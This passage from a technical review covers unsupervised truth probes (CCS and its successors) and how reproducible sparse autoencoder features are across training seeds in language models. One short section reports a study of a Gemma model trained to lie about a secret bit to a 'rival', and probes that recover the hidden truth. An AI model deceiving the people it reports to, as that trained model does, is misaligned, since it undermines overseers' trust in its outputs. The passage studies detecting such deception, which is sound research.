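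This works only for someone who already knows what "and" means. The statement "A and B" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. Swapping the words "true" and "false" in that rule gives the rule for "or", which is false when both parts are false and true otherwise. The rule for "not" stays the same under the swap, so exchanging true with false and "and" with "or" leaves all of propositional logic intact. Someone who had the two connectives the wrong way round would conclude that "Snow is black" is in the true group, and no further combination of statements would expose the mistake. Because the swap doesn't change "not", a loss based on negation can't determine the sign either.

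The assumption is modest in practice, because the researchers write the sentences and know English, and they don't need to know whether grass is green. But the sign then comes from their knowledge of a word, not from the activations. The remedy also requires the probe to work on compound sentences. Burns and colleagues offer it as possible in principle, but in their experiments they used the better of the two labellings. The remedy also wouldn't show that the feature is truth, since a consistent but mistaken person's beliefs follow the same rules.

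### A few labels or a learned scale

A few labelled questions are usually enough to settle the sign. Suppose a probe with the right orientation is correct 71% of the time and its errors are independent. If we choose the orientation that makes the probe correct on most of the labelled questions, we will choose the right one about 85% of the time with five questions and about 99% of the time with 25. The labelled questions can be easy, provided that the direction represents the same thing on hard ones.

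In 2024, a team at the research group EleutherAI described VINC-S, a successor to CCS. The team used labelled examples to choose the sign with the higher AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one.

Another option is Platt scaling, which replaces a probe's raw score u with s(αu + β) and learns α and β. A negative α reverses the probe's answers. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for such probes, uses learnable scaling parameters to avoid the sign ambiguity. But if training fits α and β to the symmetric CCS loss alone, (α, β) and (−α, −β) do equally well. Determining the sign also requires labels or something equivalent to them.

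### Features that satisfy the loss

One bit of information fixes the sign, but the larger problem is that the direction may have nothing to do with truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve zero CCS loss. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, and the probe's answer is "yes" exactly when the number of letters is even. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to n questions, all with zero loss, and only one gives the true answer to every question.

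A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p with 1 − p leaves the symmetric loss unchanged, whether for one question or all of them. Any probe can therefore be changed to give any other set of answers, with the same loss, by making this replacement for the right questions.

The theorems cover all possible probes, but a linear probe can't produce most of these answer patterns on a large dataset, and training might avoid the ones it can. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, but point out that the argument for CCS then depends on which probes training happens to find rather than on the logical properties of truth.

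They tested this on IMDb movie reviews, where the task is to tell whether a review is positive. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to chance. Principal components and k-means, a standard clustering method, separated the prompts by their last word instead. So did many of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the activations did contain their sentiment.

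At first sight, this result is puzzling. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them the same output and have a high consistency loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by features that combine two others. Let y be 1 for the "Yes" text and −1 for the "No" text. Let w be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let t be 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Suppose that the activation is

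y**a** + w**b** + yw**c** + yt**d**

where **a**, **b**, **c** and **d** are vectors. The completed text is true exactly when yt = 1, so **d** is the truth direction. If w and t are balanced, the mean of the "Yes" texts is **a** and the mean of the "No" texts is −**a**. Subtracting these means and then taking the difference within a pair leaves

2(w**c** + t**d**)

The subtraction cancels the plain word feature **b** but leaves **c**, its combination with the answer. Truth is also a property of the question combined with the answer, so the subtraction can't remove **c** and keep truth. If **c** is longer than **d**, the word contributes more to the difference than truth does.

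In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice into each prompt. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the sentiment of the review poorly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not track an opinion at all, and could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's statement matches the one at the end of the text.

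The effect depended on the model and the data. On a dataset about the topics of texts, principal components still gave the right answer despite the added words, because the topic was more prominent. A single statement of Alice's opinion had little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers repeated it five times. In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answers Alice would give on new texts about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave correct ones. Laurito and colleagues tried this experiment on three other models and could not reproduce the effect.

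### Replies to the criticism

One response is to remove the distracting features before searching. In the formula above, the average of the two centred activations in a pair is w**b**, which depends on the added word but not on truth. Laurito and colleagues therefore cluster the pairs by this average and subtract the means within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster, the mean of the "Yes" texts is **a** + **b** + **c**. Subtracting it removes the unwanted combination, leaving a difference of 2t**d** within each pair.

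They tested this on Mistral-7B, using movie reviews with a distracting feature:

| Method | Random words | Random words, with clusters | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Top principal component of differences | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | – | 85% | – |

This is a large improvement where the distraction was strong. However, the method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth, and it leaves in place any feature that doesn't form clusters. It also didn't fix a problem that Farquhar and colleagues had found, which is that CCS's results depend on the prompt. On a set of tricky claims, CCS reached 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. With clustering, it reached 65% and 76%.

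A model that can write in the voice of many people probably represents what each of them would say is true. Those representations would satisfy negation-consistency just as well as the model's own knowledge does. Burns had suggested that there might be few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since predicting internet text requires modelling the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They showed experimentally that a search can select a distractor instead of the model's knowledge, but they didn't count a model's belief-like features, so whether there are few or many remains open.

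Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Twenty such directions had similar accuracy. On the question-answering model UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features. Burns objected that the directions might all sort the statements in the same way and so be equivalent in practice.

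A small example supports the objection. If all true statements lie at (1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1), each axis classifies them perfectly, although the axes are perpendicular. The difference in means, along (1, 1), captures the only feature there is. Roger found the same pattern in the models. Removing the difference in means reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. The choice of direction therefore hardly matters for classifying statements, but it does matter for interventions, because someone who deleted the CCS direction and saw no change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use truth.

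Roger also found that the probes were often overconfident on new questions. Even when their accuracy was high, their loss on these questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 for every text. The probes could therefore be accurate without having the property that was supposed to identify truth.

EleutherAI's VINC-S added the requirement that a statement and its paraphrases get similar scores, and it can also use labels. The team tested it on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions without such errors and tested them on harder questions with them. Averaged over layers, VINC-S with its best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference in means and 0.611 for the simpler contrastive method. The team called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful.

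### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, investigated why CCS works when it does. They trained probes with each loss alone on five datasets where the full method does well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. A probe can easily satisfy the consistency loss by using a direction along which the activations hardly vary, because every output is then close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with high variance instead.

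Schouten and Bloem conclude that a direction should be consistent relative to its variance. For a unit vector v, they compare the variation of the sums x⁺ + x⁻ with that of the separate activations:

Σ(v·x⁺ + v·x⁻)² − Σ[(v·x⁺)² + (v·x⁻)²] = 2 Σ(v·x⁺)(v·x⁻)

The result is strongly negative when the two halves of each pair lie far from zero on opposite sides. The vectors v that minimize it are eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the data, so finding them requires no random initialization or training runs that could converge to different solutions. The sign of v is still undetermined, as with a principal component.

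The two methods can still give different directions. Suppose that along one axis the two halves of a pair are always 1 and −1, in either order, while along another each half is 3 or −3 at random. The differences have a variance of 4 on the first axis and 18 on the second, so the principal component lies along the second, which is only noise. The average product of the two halves is −1 on the first axis and 0 on the second, so solving the eigenproblem gives the first.

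The table shows the difference in Llama-2-7B. It gives accuracies in percent for some of the nine datasets, with activations taken either at the answer or at the full stop after it. The CCS figures are the lowest, median and highest of 30 runs.

| Dataset | Token | CCS | Top principal component | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | Answer | 99, 99, 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities and their countries | Full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 |
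| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more likely?) | Answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | Answer | 46, 50, 61 | 49 | 50 |

The eigenproblem matches CCS where CCS is reliable. When CCS's results vary with the random seed, the eigenproblem gives a single answer within the range of those results, which is more convenient but not more accurate.

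Its main advantage is that it returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly it contrasts the pairs. For Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. For SNLI, the eigenvalues are more spread out, as they generally are on datasets where CCS is unreliable. When they are spread out, several features differ between the two halves of a pair, so the search may find a feature other than truth.

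On COPA, two eigenvalues stand out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values on the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, one item asks what happened after a host served dinner to his guests, and the direction separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction was 70% accurate at picking the right answer, slightly better than the best CCS run. A distracting feature therefore ranked first, even though nobody had deliberately added one to the data. The eigenvalues showed that there was more than one candidate direction, but Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples and check against labels to identify each one.

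### Truth and polarity

The same method can look for several features at once. Schouten and Bloem took statements about which country a city is in and varied both the country and the polarity, meaning whether the statement contains "not". Each city then gives four statements:

| Statement | Polarity | Claim without "not" | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | affirmative | true | true |
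| Paris is in Spain | affirmative | false | false |
| Paris is not in France | negated | true | false |
| Paris is not in Spain | negated | false | true |

These statements form six pairs, and the two statements in each pair differ in exactly two of the last three columns. Each column changes in four of the six pairs, so the design does not favor any of the three features. Which feature comes first depends on how strongly the model represents each one.

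In Llama-2, the first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by the truth of the claim without "not", and the third by polarity. This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' earlier finding that truth and polarity share a subspace. The discovery about the model is that each of these directions lines up with a feature people can name, though the names come from labels. The directions are also perpendicular, but this follows from the method, which computes eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, and these can always be chosen to be perpendicular.

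The table also shows how a search can go wrong even with labels. The last two columns are identical for affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those statements could learn either feature or any mixture of them. The columns are opposites for negated statements, so a probe that had learned the wrong feature would classify every true negated statement as false.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term perfect aliasing for when two labels agree on every case, and demonstrates it with a game. A model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted to those cases is equally a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

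In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, a probe fitted on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival cases. The activations still contained the secret bit, since a probe fitted on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much separating the labels helped. Labels fix the sign of a direction only for data in which the competing features keep the same relation to each other.

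### Tests on harder data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) retested CCS, principal components and newer methods on Llama 3.1 models. They still chose the sign with the higher AUROC. One of their datasets consists of political statements that differ in both accuracy and leaning. Most methods separated these statements by leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

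They also varied the balance of the training data, since someone looking for malicious code, for instance, will have mostly harmless examples. The formula for the activation shows why imbalance could hurt CCS. If the right answer is always "Yes", then t is always 1, the mean of the "Yes" texts contains all of **d**, and subtracting that mean removes truth completely. If the right answer is "Yes" 99% of the time, the subtraction leaves about 4% of the variance that truth would have in balanced data.

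No method did reliably well on any of the tests. Combining several unsupervised probes sometimes helped, as did adding labelled examples from an easier task, but neither worked reliably.

Some later label-free methods don't use a linear probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests one that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In one test, the method compares pairs of poems, and an arbitrary rule makes the poem that mentions the sun the better one. The method did no better than random guessing, as expected, because nothing in the model links mentioning the sun to the quality of a poem.

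## Whether separate training runs find the same features

Changing only the random starting weights can change the direction that a CCS probe learns or the atoms that an SAE learns. If SAEs find the features that a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds should find the same features. Published results range from 30% of features shared to an average similarity above 0.8, partly because the studies measure agreement differently.

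### How to measure agreement

Two runs may learn the same atoms in a different order, so researchers have to match them across runs. They usually compare atoms by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two unit vectors. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Researchers can pair each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several atoms can then share a neighbour. If one run has two near-copies of an atom and the other has only one, both copies count as found. One-to-one matching prevents this, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

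A study then reports either the average similarity of the matched pairs or the share of pairs above a threshold, often 0.7. The two can give quite different impressions, as an example with four matched pairs shows:

| Similarities of the four pairs | Average | Share at or above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |

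The last two rows are almost the same, but the threshold puts them at opposite extremes. The average ranks the first row lowest, although only that row has any atoms that agree exactly.

Two matched atoms with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46° apart, so they can still differ considerably. In a large space, though, 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given line typically has an absolute similarity of about 0.15 to it. Among 16 random directions in eight dimensions, the closest typically has a similarity of about 0.68, so a score from a small artificial test means little unless it is compared with chance.

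Comparing atoms doesn't show whether two latents are active on the same inputs, because a latent's activity depends on its encoder. Some scores also use the absolute value of the similarity, so an atom and its negation count as a perfect match.

### Two studies with different answers

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents twice, once by encoder rows and once by atoms, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents, each time with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

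Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict the latent's activity with 87% accuracy. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different description. A single run can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not provide a complete list of the model's features.

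They also warn that comparisons of public SAEs can be misleading. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between latents in that collection may come partly from their shared starting point.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report much better agreement. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity of atoms after one-to-one matching. For TopK SAEs it was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. The two studies of Pythia-160M differ in several ways:

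| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Output of the sixth MLP layer | Residual stream at layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| What they compare | Encoder rows and atoms | Atoms |
| Score | Share of latents that pass both tests | Average absolute similarity |
| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.82 |

The choice of score explains only part of the gap. About 83% of the matched pairs in Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs had a similarity above 0.58, so most of their atoms had a fairly close partner. The setup probably matters too. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell when they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. Song and colleagues used a dictionary half the size, and for each type of SAE they reported the sparsity setting that gave the best agreement. For TopK on Pythia-160M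 this was 20 active latents, the lowest of the six values they tried. However, their training was shorter, which should have lowered agreement.

The studies also disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with ReLU SAEs scoring only 0.47 on Pythia-160M and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B. Inactive latents probably lowered these scores. Many latents in the Pythia ReLU SAEs were almost never active, and these had very low similarity between runs. For example, if 40% of latents have a similarity of 0.1 and the rest have 0.75, the average is 0.49, even though the frequently active latents agree well.

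Frequency also matters within TopK SAEs. Matched latents active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, while those active on more than 26,700 per million averaged 0.96. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest latents had no counterparts in other runs, while the most common had counterparts in every run. The pattern was less regular between these extremes, and many unmatched latents were active more often than typical shared ones.

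Song and colleagues also tested recovery on artificial data with 16 true directions in eight dimensions. The average absolute similarity to the true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for ReLU. Random directions in so few dimensions would score close to 0.63. The true weights could be negative, which a ReLU code cannot represent. The version of TopK in the paper's proofs keeps negative weights. If the experiment also used that version, the gap may come from how the two methods treat signs.

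### How often each latent reappears

A single score for a pair of dictionaries doesn't show which latents are reproducible. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. All of them saw the same activations in the same order. The researchers took one SAE as a reference and searched the other 95 for atoms with a similarity of at least 0.7 to each of its atoms:

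reappearance probability ≈ (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

A latent with a match in 57 of the other SAEs has an estimated probability of 0.6. With this many runs, the standard error is at most about 0.05. A latent is called stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average probability was 0.75, so we should expect to find 75% of one run's atoms in a second run. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but this test is looser because it ignores the encoder. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one matching made little difference here, as the two methods agreed on about 98% of the matched latents.

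Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. In descriptions written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one responded to "no longer" and similar expressions.

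To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random latents from each group to zero separately. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the unstable latents' lower frequency. This overcompensated, since four times 0.18% is 0.72%. Even so, removing stable latents reduced explained variance much more. It also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more when the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into the model.

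Stable latents more often had very large weights, which may explain part of this difference. The result also concerns random groups of latents, so a few unstable latents could still be important. But it suggests that seed dependence mostly affects the less influential part of a dictionary.

More training does not remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less therefore doesn't hold everywhere.

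### The same plane with different axes

When an atom fails to reappear, the second run may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have described the same part with other atoms. Suppose that activations fill a circle around the offset in some plane. One SAE has three atoms in this plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point on the circle lies along an atom or between two neighbouring ones, so the SAE can rebuild it exactly with at most two non-negative weights. A second SAE with atoms at 60°, 180° and 300° does equally well. The comparison between them depends entirely on the measure:

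| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of atoms with a similarity of at least 0.7 | 0% |
| Average absolute similarity after matching | 1 |
| Share of the second SAE's atoms that lie in the first one's plane | 100% |

The nearest atoms in the two SAEs are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and none of them match. The score based on absolute similarity is perfect because each atom in one SAE is the exact negative of an atom in the other, although the latents in each such pair respond most strongly to opposite inputs. Both SAEs have found the plane, and the data give no reason to prefer either set of axes.

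Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2. They used effective rank to measure how many dimensions a set of atoms fills. The effective rank is 3 if the atoms spread evenly over three perpendicular directions and closer to 1 if most of them lie near one line. In a space of 768 dimensions, it was about 500 for unstable atoms and 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms accounted for another run's unstable atoms almost as well as for its own.

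This overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 232 dimensions. In a more convincing test, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize unstable atoms in one run and applied it to another. It reached an F1 score of about 0.7 on both runs, while labelling every atom as unstable would score about 0.2 at most. Unstable atoms therefore lie in much the same recognizable region in every run.

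Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show that features in a shared plane can produce this kind of instability. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 in a single plane, and made each activation the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs found the 80 unrestricted features in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the subspaces they spanned were more alike across runs than random subspaces. These latents probably also had components outside the plane. If they had been spread around the plane alone, they would have reappeared more often, because 20 such latents would almost always include one within 46° of any direction in the plane.

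Unlike the circle, this plane contains 20 definite features, and the data held enough information to recover some of them. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations for which exactly one unstable latent was active and added that latent's atom to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has identified everything else correctly, the result is the true feature. Clustering these results gave directions much closer to the true ones. The method requires knowing how many features the plane contains, so it isn't practical, but it shows that SAEs can disagree about features even when the data are sufficient to recover them. They also caution that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability in real models.

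### Features that fill a circle or a curve

Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction is the feature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this kind of curved, low-dimensional shape a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B they found manifolds for days, colours, temperatures and ages, among other concepts. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the manifold.

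An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. In the global solution, a small fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the whole shape, and their weights give the position on it. In the local solution, each atom covers one stretch of the shape. Suppose that the seven days lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at 0°:

| Solution | Atoms | Code for Wednesday (103°) |
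|---|---|---|
| Global | Three, at 0°, 120° and 240° | 0.34 on the first atom and 1.13 on the second |
| Local | Seven, one for each day | 1 on the atom for Wednesday |

The local solution needs more atoms but has a lower L0, so sparsity favours it when many latents are available. If only one latent may be active, each of the seven atoms has to point exactly at a day, and separate runs should learn the same directions. A continuous circle, such as colour hue, has no special points, so the random seed could determine where seven evenly spaced atoms fall on it.

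Bhalla and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for the global solution. An ideal sparse encoder will rebuild the manifold from k atoms if those atoms span the space containing it, any two atoms in the dictionary have an absolute similarity below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is low. For a circle in a plane, k is 2, so the similarity must be below 1/3. However, an SAE with non-negative weights needs at least three atoms to cover a circle around its offset, so ordinary SAEs can't always reach this ideal.

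In practice, SAEs mixed the two solutions. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. They call this dilution, because many overlapping latents each cover part of the manifold and no small group covers all of it. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

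They argue that this explains disagreement between seeds, because many sets of atoms can cover the same shape. The argument fits the results of Gerasimov and colleagues. However, the main experiments on Llama compare types of SAE, not seeds, so they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from curved features.

If the meaningful unit is a group of latents, researchers need a way to find the groups. Similarity between atoms is a poor guide, because the atoms of a global solution can be perpendicular and those of a local solution can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit a model from physics to these values:

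p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. Jᵢⱼ measures whether latents i and j are active together more or less often than expected from the rest of the model. Within a group, J is positive in a global solution. In a local solution it is strongly negative, because an input has only one position on the shape. A large J of either sign therefore suggests that the two latents belong to the same group.

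In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, J separated the three groups clearly, but cosine similarity between atoms did not. The method also found a group of latents that track measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

### What each type of SAE can find

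An SAE has difficulty capturing a circle because it is designed to find directions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every encoder similarly assumes something about how concepts are arranged.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three groups of activations lie along a line at 1, 2 and 3, a threshold can separate the first or the last group from the others, but no single threshold can isolate the middle one. A TopK latent is active when its value is among the k largest, so its region depends on the values of the other latents and can have a more complicated shape. These regions mostly divide the space by angle. Because TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, it suits concepts that all have the same number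 of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limitations on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. In 128 dimensions, with five clusters that filled between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. The other autoencoders varied the number of active latents to suit each cluster.

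Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. This is unsurprising because SpaDE's design assumes that clusters are separated by distance. The researchers don't claim that it is the best design in general.

The same biases appear on real activations. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured points around the circle of days by their most active latent, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while ReLU SAEs divided it with flat boundaries. Two runs of the same type of SAE may therefore agree partly because they share the same built-in assumptions.

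### Making runs agree

The type of SAE and its sparsity have a large effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several options on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
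| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU by far the most stable, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's results but not with Song and colleagues'. The disagreement may arise because Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss that trains inactive latents. Greater stability usually comes with somewhat worse reconstruction. JumpReLU is a partial exception because it can match TopK's explained variance with a third as many unstable latents, but only at a higher L0.

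Putting the latents in a fixed order gives more modest gains. In the artificial test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the average similarity between runs was 0.66 for SAEs trained with nested dropout and 0.57 for ordinary ones. They also compared ordered and Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The ordered SAEs agreed better between runs on roughly the first thousand latents but worse over the whole dictionary. Ordering seems to stabilize the most important latents at the expense of later ones.

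Archetypal SAEs tie each atom to examples from the training data, which limits how much the atoms can differ between runs. Other researchers developed the method for vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text. They could not get competitive reconstruction, so they report no stability figures for it. They also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, which made the latents more stable but substantially reduced explained variance.

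Their own remedy is to pool latents from many runs. They collect the atoms of independently trained SAEs, drop any with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and keep the 16,384 that reappear most often. They then train the resulting SAE briefly on about two million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. On a standard set of tests, its results were mixed:

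| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a label from a single latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Pooling avoids most of the loss in reconstruction, but researchers have to train several SAEs to get one. During the final training, some of the selected atoms moved towards less reproducible directions. Those directions apparently help reconstruction, so leaving out everything that varies between runs would make reconstruction worse.

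### What agreement can prove

When runs with different seeds disagree, at least some latents depend on the arbitrary starting weights, so one run doesn't give a definitive list of features. The disagreement doesn't mean the latents are wrong, though. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. With so many spare latents, each run could represent the same features in several slightly different ways.

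Agreement between runs shows that a result doesn't depend on the seed, given the same data, type of SAE and sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found very few stable latents when they repeated their procedure on an untrained GPT-2, so agreement also reflects something the network has learned. But runs can produce similar features that are wrong. In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, ordinary SAEs were more similar to each other (0.57) than to the true features (0.48).

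Separate runs are likely to make the same errors whenever those errors improve the training objective, as can happen with absorption or when L0 is too low. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction can be a sign that L0 is too low. For their main comparison, they chose the sparsity that gave the highest agreement, which could therefore favour dictionaries that are consistently incomplete.

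Selecting for agreement also favours common features. Song and colleagues point out that latents for minority groups or less widely used languages may be inconsistent simply because they are rare, and researchers could wrongly dismiss them. Researchers also can't detect a bias that every run shares by changing only the seed. They have to change the data or the SAE type, or test what the latents do inside the network.

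## Choosing features by explanation and by effect

Researchers need evidence from outside the SAE to catch an error that every training run shares. This evidence can come from descriptions of the latents in words or from their effects on the model's output. A description covers the inputs that activate a latent, while the effects depend on what the rest of the network does with it, so a latent can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

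### Automatic interpretation

A large SAE has far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers use a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a procedure with four steps:

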